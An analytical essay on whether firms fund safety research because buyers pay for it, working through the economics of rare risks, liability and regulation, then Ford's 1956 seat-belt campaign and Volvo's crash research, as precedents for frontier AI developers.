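# Safety Research That Sells: Cars, Aircraft and Medicines as Precedents for AI Developers

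## The claim to be tested and the economics behind it

Safety research is the work of finding out how a product can hurt people and how to prevent it. For example, car makers crash cars into barriers, and drug companies give new medicines to volunteers and count the side effects. A firm may pay for this work because a law requires it, because courts could order the firm to compensate people injured by a defective product (product liability), or because it expects customers to choose the safer product or pay more for it. Marketable safety research is safety work that a firm funds because it expects buyers to pay for the result.

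A common view of how such research behaves comes down to four statements:

1. Firms fund safety work when they expect buyers to pay for it.
2. That work goes to visible risks, meaning harms frequent or obvious enough for buyers to notice and compare between products, and to harms that fall on the buyers themselves.
3. Rare catastrophic risks, meaning harms too infrequent to show up in a buyer's experience or a normal test but very large when they happen, fell only under regulation.
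4. The same holds for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The statement about regulation is the easiest to refute because it includes the word "only". A single firm that cut a rare catastrophic risk for commercial reasons would refute it as worded. A regulated industry in which such a risk stayed high would cast doubt on regulation as the remedy without undermining the diagnosis.

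The claim matters to the history of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Part of the field works on alignment, which means making a model do what its developers and users intend. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, so a company can justify alignment research as product development. Much of the field's growth might therefore be explained by commercial demand, or by researchers' and donors' worry about catastrophe. The two explanations predict different mixes of work. If demand was the main cause, funding should have concentrated on failures that customers meet every day, and research on extremely rare disasters should have struggled to find commercial sponsors.

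### What buyers can observe

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer learns by using the product. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. For example, a patient who recovers from having an appendix removed does not learn from the recovery whether the organ was diseased.

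Safety can be a search, experience or credence quality. A shopper can see a seat belt in the showroom, and an owner finds out within weeks if the brakes pull to one side. A risk that the steering will fail once in ten million miles is a credence quality, because nearly all owners of the weak design have the same trouble-free experience as owners of the sound one.

When buyers learn of a danger, they can react strongly, as examples in Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) show. The painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% of its market to 5% after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules, and recovered only to 24% after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons. Audi's US sales dropped from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 after reports of cars accelerating on their own. A government study later blamed the drivers, so belief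 in the danger was enough to reduce sales, whether or not the cars were at fault. Polinsky and Shavell expect much weaker reactions, or none, where a harm is small, infrequent, hard to trace to the product, delayed by many years, or concealed.

They also give examples that count against the idea that buyers ignore rare risks. Cirrus Design became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part because it fitted a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground after a loss of control, though most pilots will never need it. In the experiments that Polinsky and Shavell cite, people tended to overestimate unlikely causes of death and underestimate likely ones. Safety equipment that protects against a rare harm can therefore sell if buyers can picture the harm and would suffer it themselves. It is harder to sell when buyers cannot picture the harm or cannot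 tell whether the product prevents it.

Outsiders can help by turning a credence quality into something a buyer can look up. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that the ten largest US newspapers published 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009, and they argue that reporters and regulators watch widely sold products most closely. By that reasoning, a popular AI product should face fairly strong market pressure over harms to its own users, if someone can detect those harms and trace them to the product.

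### How many uses it takes to see a rare harm

Simple probability shows how far experience can take a buyer, or a tester. Suppose that each use of a product carries the same small chance *p* of a harm, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that one use passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* uses all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the observer needs enough uses to bring that figure down to 5%:

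(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 2.996/*p*. Statisticians round this to 3/*p* and call it the rule of three.

| Risk per use | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once (exact) | Rule of three (3/*p*) | Chance of seeing it at least once in 300 uses |
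|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | 0.03% |

In reverse, the rule means that someone who has seen *n* uses without harm can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred harmless uses rule out a risk much above 1 in 100, but not a risk of 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic limits which risks a drug trial can detect before a medicine goes on sale. It also suggests that buyers differ in how quickly they can detect a risk, since an operator with hundreds of machines in daily service reaches 3/*p* uses far sooner than a family with one car.

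If the risk really is *p*, then the 3/*p* uses that the rule calls for produce three harms on average. An industry can accept this as a way to learn about a failure that costs a repair bill, but not about one that kills thousands of people. Somebody therefore has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by other means, such as analysing the design or testing parts under extreme load.

The formula also makes the generous assumption that uses are independent. A design fault shared by every copy of a product can stay harmless through millions of uses, then cause many failures together when conditions change. A long record without failures therefore proves less than the formula implies.

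### Who bears the harm

Even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for the safety of other people. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller an externality. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected accident losses to the buyer. Buyers who understand the guard will pay for it, and manufacturers will fit it. If $80 of those losses fell on bystanders instead, the guard would be just as valuable to society but would save the buyer only $20. A buyer who considered only their own losses would not spend $25 on it.

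Most products can harm both their buyers and third parties. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Buyers' interest in working brakes also protects pedestrians. But buyers' interests do not protect fishermen ruined by an oil spill or families living beside a chemical plant that explodes. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that market forces do not penalise firms for harming such strangers.

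Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, expected many AI harms to fall on people other than the customer, as the oil spill did. A biased tool for predicting reoffending hurts defendants, while the customer is a court. A faulty AI system inside critical infrastructure could hurt a large part of the public. They cite Microsoft as a company that recognized the problem itself and called for regulation of facial recognition. They reason that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they earn it, unless liability or regulation makes misuse expensive.

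### Market, liability and regulation

Askell and colleagues identify three pressures on a company to make its products safe, besides its staff's wish to avoid doing harm: market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or industry. Market forces work when buyers care about safety, have accurate information and act on it, and the company expects to deal with them again. Liability works when victims can identify and sue the company and the company can pay. Regulation works when the regulator understands the risk well enough to write a sensible rule and has the power to enforce it.

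Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for harm to strangers than for harm to customers. They doubt that it adds much for popular products, where buyers and regulators already press for safety. They discuss a study by George Priest, who found no discernible effect on US accident rates during the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability suits multiplied. Priest used broad categories of accident, so he could have missed a small improvement in products. Studies of small private aircraft found that manufacturers' liability and defence costs rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but the researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. All of this evidence concerns fairly ordinary accidents, so it is a poor guide to whether the threat of a lawsuit would restrain a firm that might cause a disaster.

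Steven Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), bears more directly on disasters. It names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms can escape liability when causation is hard to prove. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people would get a disease anyway, and a product adds 5 more cases. Each of the 15 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that the product caused their illness. A court that requires the product to be the more likely cause will reject all 15 claims, and the firm pays nothing for the 5 cases it did cause. Under proportional liability, the firm would owe each patient a third of their loss, which adds up to the right total. *Causation and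 Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) covers the case for each approach. Proportional liability still requires someone to have noticed the extra cases, so the rule of three applies here too.

The other gap is that an injurer may not have enough money to pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer who can spend *x* on care to lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. Society does best when the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But an injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can pay at most *y*. If that injurer is neutral about risk and must pay whenever an accident happens, they minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. For example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000.

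Shavell's larger example is an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves society $10 million in expectation but saves the utility only $2 million, so a utility that considers only its own finances will reject the precaution if it costs more than $2 million. The utility may also build a plant that it should not have built. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI in a footnote, where they say that a company may give the risk of a catastrophe too little weight if its ability to pay caps the expected cost.

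A negligence rule narrows this gap, because a firm that took proper care owes nothing and so has more to gain from taking it. But courts must then be able to determine what proper care was, which is hardest for a new technology. Compulsory insurance can close the gap if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care at all. A minimum-assets rule shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case.

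That leaves direct regulation, which can require precautions before firms build or sell a product. Its strongest form is prior approval, which bars a product from sale until a public authority has accepted the evidence for it. Polinsky and Shavell cite research crediting US car safety standards with large reductions in deaths, along with a study that found little effect from the rules on general consumer products. Shavell objects that firms need only comply, so rules do not make them pay for the risk that remains. Regulators also have limited knowledge, since they cannot observe a one-in-a-million failure any more easily than buyers can. But unlike buyers, they can demand design analysis, safety margins and reports of near misses from every firm.

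For these reasons Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either liability or regulation can work better than the other, and that using both is generally best. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and find that in some circumstances regulation should replace lawsuits altogether. These results make it reasonable to expect that harms that are rare, fall on strangers and exceed the firm's assets will be left to regulation alone, though neither result implies it.

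Competition can weaken all these incentives. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one AI company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and every company ends up with a riskier system and no better position. They acknowledge that this depends on a real advantage to being early, which may not exist. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market first, do not race similarly. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces together have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their safety failures. They allow that trying to build a big lead may be a poor strategy in such races, in which case regulation would deserve less of the credit.

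## Ford's 1956 campaign to sell safety

Markets should have handled the risk of car crashes fairly well in the 1950s, because crashes were common and much of the harm fell on the people who had bought the cars. In 1954, about one American car in ten had an accident, 38,000 people died and 1.5 million were injured, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation. But for years American car makers held that "safety doesn't sell", and their main evidence was a campaign in which Ford presented its 1956 cars as safer than their rivals.

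Ronan concluded that the campaign had shown the opposite. Several of his key figures come secondhand from Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose criticism of the car industry helped bring about federal regulation. Others come from two doctoral dissertations of the early 1970s.

### Nash's belts and the Cornell research

In 1949 Nash Motors, one of the smaller American car makers, installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. A year later, the company found that owners had used only about 1,000 of them. George Romney, who ran Nash's successor, later told Congress that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out.

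Nash's seat belts were a poor test of the demand for safety, because buyers had not chosen them and Nash had given buyers little reason to think about crashes. Nash promoted the belts as part of its reclining seats (Gringhuis, 1969, *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed, on Automobile Print Advertising*). One billboard showed a grandmotherly woman asleep in a reclined seat with a belt holding her in place. Nash dropped the belts in 1950, explaining that some owners had not known their cars had them and others could not find them under the seat.

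Cornell University's research contradicted another belief held by many drivers, that they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. In 1951 an insurance company and a maker of seat belts asked Cornell to find out how people were injured in car accidents. Hugh DeHaven, who had studied how people survive falls and plane crashes, led the work. For sixty days, police officers and doctors in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled in detailed forms about every wreck. The first results, published in December 1954, showed that ejection from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. The researchers suggested seat belts and stronger door latches.

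The US military sponsored the project at first. Ford then offered a large contribution, but the project's new director refused it because money from a single company might make the research look biased. He sought support from the other large car makers. Chrysler agreed and General Motors (GM) declined. From 1955 to 1957, Ford and Chrysler together paid $600,000, half of the budget.

Ford had also run its own crash research since 1951, under Alex Haynes, an engineer from the aviation industry. In 1955 it compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matching them by make, weight, age, speed and type of impact. Injuries of any degree were about 60% lower in the cars with belts. The sample was small, and Ford had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, it is hard to call all of this marketable safety research, because Haynes started four years before the sales campaign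 and public money had paid for much of the work that Ford relied on.

### The Lifeguard package

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division and later became US Secretary of Defense, wanted to sell the results. Under the name "Lifeguard Design", every 1956 Ford had door latches designed to stay shut in a crash, a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass, and a steering wheel with its hub set six inches below the rim, so that the wheel would collapse slowly under the driver. Seat belts and padding for the instrument panel and sun visors were optional.

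Ronan lists $16 for the padding and $25 for padding and belts together. The $9 difference matches the price for belts in The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, the museum's catalogue entry for the sales brochure. Ronan says Ford supplied the options at cost, while Ford (2021) says it sold them below cost. Either way, the campaign could pay for itself only by selling more cars. Making belts standard would have been a much larger financial risk, costing Ford about $37.5 million at $5 a belt and five belts a car on the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell.

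Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21,792,797, and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, for safety. In September 1955 it crashed two cars carrying early crash-test dummies in front of an audience near Detroit. It sent dealers brochures that compared photographs of crashed Fords and Chevrolets, and on live television a crane lifted a car by its seat belts. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records an advertisement for *Parents' Magazine* with that slogan. The campaign plans gave safety, styling and performance about equal weight.

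Ford's advertising seems to have influenced GM, its largest rival, to offer seat belts. In 1954 the American Medical Association had asked manufacturers to consider belts, but this did not persuade GM. In 1955 GM's safety engineer chaired an industry committee whose report called belts "not essential for safe driving" and advised companies not to offer them. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry's association never published it. By late autumn that year, while Ford's advertisements were running, GM had decided to offer belts as an option.

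### What buyers ordered

According to Ford, buyers ordered the padding on 45% of its 1956 cars. In their first years as options, automatic transmission had attracted 25% of buyers, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4%. The comparison favors the padding, since an automatic transmission cost far more than $16. Still, nearly half of the buyers paid extra for something that would help them only in a crash.

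Ronan gives two figures for the share of buyers who ordered belts and does not reconcile them. The first, one in seven or about 14%, comes from a Ford press release that Ronan quotes from Nader. The second, 11.2%, comes from a dissertation by Paul Halpern. On the Ford Division's 1,468,730 customers, the difference is about 45,000 cars. Halpern is also Ronan's source for a questionnaire in which 14% of Ford buyers named safety as their most important motive. This is so close to one in seven that somebody may have confused the two findings, though there is no proof of it.

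McNamara told Congress that demand for seat belts had far exceeded expectations. He said buckle makers had been supplying about 50 buckles a month, mainly for aircraft, and Ford suddenly needed 1,000 a day. Dealers ran short, so sales may understate demand. Across the industry, probably no more than 5% to 7% of buyers of 1956 cars bought belts.

Surveys found more interest in safety, but they are weaker evidence. In one at the Chicago Automobile Show, 31% of people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Gringhuis interviewed John Crawford, an advertising professor sent by an agency to a car show that year to learn what interested visitors. Crawford watched people kick tyres and admire the styling, but heard almost nothing about safety until he reached the lobby, where researchers were asking visitors what mattered most about the new cars. He suspected that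 people said "safety" because they thought it was the right answer.

Orders are more reliable because buyers had to pay for them, and they show a difference between safety features that the slogan "safety doesn't sell" misses. Padding cost more than belts but outsold them by three or four to one. A likely reason is that padding works without any effort from the driver, while someone has to fasten a belt on every trip. Many people also feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, but Cornell found that only 0.2% of accidents that caused injuries involved a fire afterwards and 0.3% involved submersion.

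### Sales, and the end of the campaign

The usual story is that the cars sold badly. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, says that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches when the 1956 Ford failed to sell. Ford's factory sales did fall by 25.5% that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. The shares of new car registrations that Ronan reports do not show a collapse either:

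| Share of US registrations | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company, all makes | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Ford cars only | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford's share rose slightly in the year of the campaign. Chevrolet, its direct competitor, gained much more, although GM's total share stayed at 50.8% because its other makes lost ground. Gringhuis quotes an internal Ford report from March 1966 that used model-year figures, found Ford's share almost unchanged, and called the campaign a success. Congress was considering car safety that month, so Ford had a reason to judge the campaign favorably. Gringhuis disagreed with the report, arguing that Ford should have compared itself with Chevrolet, the closest car in price and prestige.

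Both sides of this dispute agree that styling mattered a great deal. GM had substantially restyled the Chevrolet for 1956 and was promoting a new V-8 engine, while Ford had hardly changed its cars. In 1957 Ford went back to advertising styling and performance, and it outsold Chevrolet. Some Ford officials said that the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company expected in a bad year, but Ronan got this claim from Nader and Halpern, and it depends on how accurate Ford's forecast was. The registrations rule out a disaster, but they are not enough to estimate how many 1956 Fords the company would have sold with ordinary advertising.

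Chevrolet pulled ahead from late December 1955. In late January Ford's management told its public relations department to play down safety, new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer none of them mentioned it. Ford kept the safety package on its 1957 cars but added nothing new to it. Executives blamed falling sales for the change. This fits the timing, and managers may well have believed that safety was hurting sales even if it was not the cause of the fall.

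A second explanation is that McNamara had promoted safety mainly to make up for old styling, so Ford would have had little reason to continue once it had a new design to sell. Ronan takes this from Nader and Halpern, but the 1966 Ford report gives it some independent support, saying that Ford relied on safety to compete with Chevrolet. McNamara also seems to have cared about safety itself. According to Joel Eastman's dissertation, he told sceptical colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act.

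The third explanation is pressure from GM. Nader wrote that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, telephoned Ford's head of sales to complain that the campaign was damaging people's attitude to driving. He also wrote that GM executives appealed to senior Ford managers who had once worked for GM. Ronan names Eastman and Halpern among the critics who suspected GM, but he cites only Nader for the call and the appeals. He cites the updated 1972 edition of Nader's book, published two years after GM paid Nader $425,000 to settle a lawsuit. GM's record on belts makes the story plausible, but Ronan goes beyond his evidence when he states as fact that GM stopped the campaign.

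### Belts that broke

Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a non-profit organisation that tests products for its magazine *Consumer Reports*, bought 39 brands of seat belt and tested them with methods devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. It judged 26 of them not acceptable. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that car makers offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

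The strength of a seat belt was therefore close to a credence quality. Most owners would never crash hard enough to test it, and the rest would discover a weak buckle only during a crash.

The demand Ford had helped create made this problem larger. Ronan reports that about eight firms made car belts in the year before the campaign and 125 did in 1956, when there was no binding standard. The American Standards Association had started work on one, but the project ended after the manufacturers' association, which GM dominated, called it premature. The Society of Automotive Engineers published recommendations in November 1955, but belt makers were free to ignore them. Consumer Reports says that its test results led it to call for federal standards. In the early 1960s the U.S. House of Representatives held hearings on a bill that would have required belts sold across state lines to meet safety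 standards.

### From the 1966 act to belt-use laws

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that manufacturers put styling ahead of safety, and that cars should protect people in crashes because drivers will always make mistakes. In an article on the book, Daugherty recounts that an engineer told Nader a square foot of chrome sold ten times as many cars as the best safety door latch.

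Nader's book sold modestly until the press revealed that GM had hired private detectives to look for damaging facts about him. According to Weingroff, GM's president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966, and the publicity helped the supporters of a strong law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. It gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars, which later included one for fuel systems. Gringhuis compared car advertisements with Nader's criticisms and found no sign that the book had directly influenced the advertisements, and he thought its influence came through the government.

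The federal government began requiring seat belts in cars in 1968, according to Consumer Reports, but most people did not wear them. AAA Northeast, a motoring club, puts belt use at 11% to 14% in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many cars already had three-point belts, which hold the chest as well as the hips. Use grew fastest between 1984 and 1987, when 29 states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

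These figures undermine Ronan's estimate of the deaths caused by Ford's retreat. He multiplied Ford's forecast that belts would save 20,000 lives a year by ten years of delay to get 200,000 unnecessary deaths. The forecast assumed that everyone would wear a belt. If only 11% to 14% of people had done so, the same method would give 22,000 to 28,000 deaths.

The history of seat belts is some evidence against the claim that markets handle visible risks and leave the rest to regulators. Crashes were frequent, and buyers would have suffered the injuries themselves, yet widespread use of belts required laws for both manufacturers and drivers. Demand might have grown if Ford had persisted for more than half a year. A defender of the claim could also reply that buyers saw the danger but could not judge the remedy, because they overrated the risk of being trapped and could not spot a weak buckle.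 That reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to risks where buyers can see both the harm and whether the product prevents it.

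## Volvo's seat belt and crash research

Ford stopped advertising safety within a year, but the Swedish car maker Volvo used safety to sell cars for decades and studied tens of thousands of real crashes to find out what worked.

### Where the belt came from

Swedish work on car belts began at Vattenfall, the state power board. In the early 1950s it had about 1,500 company vehicles, and its staff travelled in around 15,000 vehicles. Its statistics on work injuries showed a marked rise in travel accidents between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall, it asked its vehicle suppliers to provide seat belts, but they showed little interest because they thought belts would frighten motorists.

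Vattenfall then gave the job to two of its own engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, who tested their ideas by dropping cars containing dummies from a crane. They produced a single diagonal strap across the chest. Vattenfall began fitting belts in its vehicles in 1956, and the diagonal belt remained the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s.

Vattenfall's fleet was large enough to reveal the pattern, as the rule of three would predict. But the car makers turned down even this large, well-informed customer, which fits poorly with the view that firms supply safety when buyers ask for it.

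Volvo changed its position after a surgeon who advised Vattenfall took the idea to Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's new head. Engellau had a personal reason to care, since a relative had died in a crash partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt, according to Volvo Cars. In 1958 he hired Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and asked him for a better belt.

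### How the three-point belt works

When a car stops suddenly, the people inside keep moving until something stops them. A good belt stops them by holding the pelvis and ribcage, the parts of the body that can best take the force. A lap belt holds the hips but leaves the upper body free to swing forward. Vattenfall's type of belt held the chest, but its buckle sat at rib height and could damage soft organs in a crash.

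Bohlin used one strap across the hips and another across the chest, joined at a low anchor point beside the seat. The straps form a V that points at the floor and stay in position under load. An older three-point design, the Griswold belt, was Y-shaped, and Volvo considers the shape the crucial difference between the two. Bohlin also wanted a belt that people could fasten with one hand, because drivers would not bother with a complicated one.

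The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* recounts that the office was unsure whether Bohlin's three-point belt was new enough for a patent, because such belts already existed. *The seat belt*, a history by Andréasson and Bäckström that Vattenfall published in 2000, includes three-point designs in the power company's own research. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* mentions a prototype that someone presented to Volvo, which Bohlin then perfected. Bohlin probably deserves credit for the version that worked best, but Volvo did not pay for all the research behind it.

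### The free patent

Bohlin's patent application dates from August 1958, and Volvo let every other car maker use the design for free. Volvo Cars says it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963, when belts had become standard in the front seats of all Volvos.

Volvo gave up licence fees and the chance to be the only maker with the best belt, but this sacrifice may have been modest. Customers at first resisted the belt, other carmakers had shown little interest in fitting belts at all, and a rival unwilling to pay for a licence could have used the diagonal type instead. The patent had only narrowly satisfied the examiners, so it might also have been open to challenge.

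By giving the design away, Volvo gained a story that it still tells in its marketing, but it lost a selling point because every car now has the belt. Most of the benefit went to people who bought other makes. Volvo (2009) estimated from general and in-house statistics that the belt had saved more than a million lives, and acknowledged that nobody collects worldwide figures. A firm that funded safety only to protect its own customers would have had little reason to give the design away, unless it valued the goodwill more than the licensing fees.

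Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden. More than three-quarters of new cars there had them by 1961, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article by the German patent office (DPMA), whereas at most 7% of American buyers had ordered them in 1956. Adoption took much longer elsewhere. In The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*, Volvo safety adviser Thomas Broberg recalls that the company toured the world with stunts and test data but still needed years to persuade the public and governments.

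### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo's most persuasive data came from a year-long analysis, begun in 1966, of all accidents in Sweden involving its cars. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared front-seat occupants who had worn the three-point belt with those who had not. The study covered 37,511 people in more than 28,000 accidents, mostly in two car models. Almost all the cars had belts, but only 26% of the belts were in use, which implies roughly 9,750 belted occupants and 27,750 unbelted ones.

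The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury. It was fully effective against ejection, the danger that Cornell's researchers had identified. Some wearers suffered cracked ribs or bruises from the belt.

Bohlin found that no belted occupant died in crashes below 60 mph, while unbelted occupants died at all speeds. People often retell this as zero deaths among belt wearers, but the finding does not rule out deaths in faster crashes. Other summaries also simplify his range of 0 to 90% for injury reduction. Volvo (2009) puts the reduction at about 50 to 60%, and Lemelson-MIT says the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%.

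By the rule of three, seeing no deaths among the 9,750 belted occupants would rule out only a risk of death above about 1 in 3,250 per accident, even if all of them had crashed below 60 mph. That is strong evidence that belts protect if unbelted occupants were dying much more often than this, but some belted occupants could still die in a larger sample.

Bohlin also did not assign belts at random. People who choose to buckle up may drive more cautiously and have milder crashes, which would make the belt look more effective than it is. Comparing people at similar speeds removes part of this bias, but two crashes at the same speed can differ in their angle and in what the car hit. Age could bias the result the other way, since older people wore belts more often and are easier to injure. The study compared Volvo occupants only with each other, so it tested the effect of wearing a belt, not whether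 Volvos were safer than other cars.

Later evidence supports Bohlin's finding that three-point belts protect people in crashes, though not the most generous accounts of that finding. Lemelson-MIT cites an estimate by the US road safety regulator that the belts reduce the risk of death in a crash by at least 45%. It also credits the 1967 paper with helping to inspire the American requirement for three-point belts in front seats. Congress had passed the safety act the year before, so the paper may have influenced the choice of belt but cannot explain the decision to regulate car makers.

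Evidence alone did not make people wear the belts, either. In Germany, the share of people wearing them rose from around 60% to over 90% only after the government introduced a 40-mark fine in 1984.

### The accident research team

Volvo made this kind of research permanent in 1970 by setting up an accident research team. *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*, a 2026 paper by Volvo researchers Jakobsson and Broberg, describes how the team's database works. The insurer Volvia covers every Volvo in Sweden for at least its first three years and notifies the team of crashes whose estimated repair costs exceed a set amount. The team receives photographs and technical details of the car, and sends the owner a questionnaire about the crash, seating positions, belt use and injuries. If injured people consent, a physician codes their medical records. Government investigations supply more information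 on fatal crashes.

By 2021 the database covered 50,950 cars and 83,840 occupants. The team also studies selected crashes closely, visiting 30 to 50 accident scenes a year according to MotorWeek's *CSI*. Volvo Cars' *40 years in the service of safety* explains that individual cases show how an injury happened and the statistics show how common that type of accident is, which helps engineers decide what to work on.

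Side-impact protection is the best-documented product of this work. The crash files showed that people were hurt when the side of the car pushed into them, so in 1991 Volvo introduced a structure that spreads the force around the occupant and absorbs energy elsewhere. In 1994 it added a torso airbag, mounted in the seat instead of the door so that it would be in the right place for people of different sizes and seating positions. It added an inflatable curtain for the head in 1998. Compared with the models just before 1991, the new structure reduced the risk of at least a moderate injury in a side impact by 54%. The reduction was 61% with the structure and torso airbag, and 72% with all three.

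Volvo's work on whiplash began less systematically. Engellau's wife Margit, a physiotherapist, kept treating people with neck injuries from car crashes and raised the matter with him at home. Head restraints became standard in Volvos in 1970, the year the team started. Volvo later developed WHIPS, a seat designed to protect the neck. *Inisiatif E.V.A*, the Indonesian edition of Volvo Cars' research page, presents the seat alongside the crash data.

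Jakobsson and Broberg also report the risk for belted drivers in each decade of cars, including crashes with moose and other large animals, for which Volvo developed a special test in the 1980s:

| Model years | At least a moderate injury, all crashes | At least a moderate injury, large-animal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| 1980s | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 1990s | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 2000s | 2.9% | 2.1% |
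| 2010s | 2.0% | 0.7% |

These figures show a large improvement, but not how much of it Volvo's research caused. Only about 30% of owners currently return the questionnaire, and Swedish roads changed over the fifty years. Crashes recorded in recent years also tend to be slightly less severe, at least in frontal impacts. Jakobsson and Broberg acknowledge these difficulties and note that data on one brand in one country do not generalise easily. The side-impact results are more convincing because they compare successive generations of cars with and without particular features.

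The paper is also relevant to the claim that safety work follows demand or law. Volvo made three-point belts standard in the outer rear seats in 1972, and later added features such as rear belt pretensioners, which tighten the belt in a crash. The two researchers say that neither law nor outside tests drove these rear-seat improvements. In the 1990s Volvo also strengthened its cars against crashes that hit only a narrow part of the front, about twenty years before American insurers introduced a test for them. The researchers are Volvo employees and so not neutral judges of the company's motives, but the dates support them on the narrow frontal crashes.

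In 2019 Volvo opened a digital library, E.V.A. (Equal Vehicles for All), and urged the rest of the industry to use it. Volvo Cars' *E.V.A. Initiative* offers more than 150 research papers for download. Rivals can learn from the papers, but they would need the underlying case files to rerun the analyses. Asked whether sharing might threaten Volvo's lead, a spokesperson said in Global Fleet's *How do you build a safe car* that "not every innovation we develop will be available immediately to the competition".

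### What the reputation earned

There is little direct evidence that buyers paid for Volvo's safety. Customers were sceptical of the three-point belt at first, perhaps partly because the diagonal belt had a poor reputation. In 1965 Volvo's dealers gave the seat an award as the feature that had done most for sales in the previous year.

Later evidence mostly shows what Volvo believed. The company built its advertising around safety, and in the 2019 answer its spokesperson treated crash protection as a competitive advantage worth guarding. A company that saw no commercial return would probably not have continued for so long. This evidence is enough to count at least some of the work as marketable safety research, but it does not show how many extra cars Volvo sold or whether buyers paid more for safety.

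### The monster truck advertisement

In October 1990 Volvo's American distributor began airing a television commercial in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo 240 station wagon. A print version quoted the driver as saying he had tried everything and the Volvo would not give.

The demonstration was fake. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reports the findings of Jim Mattox, the Texas attorney general, who investigated after a tip. The crew had reinforced the roofs of three used Volvos, first with wooden beams and later with steel, and had removed the roof pillars from the other cars. The 400 spectators were hired. According to Time, the truck had initially crushed a Volvo along with everything else.

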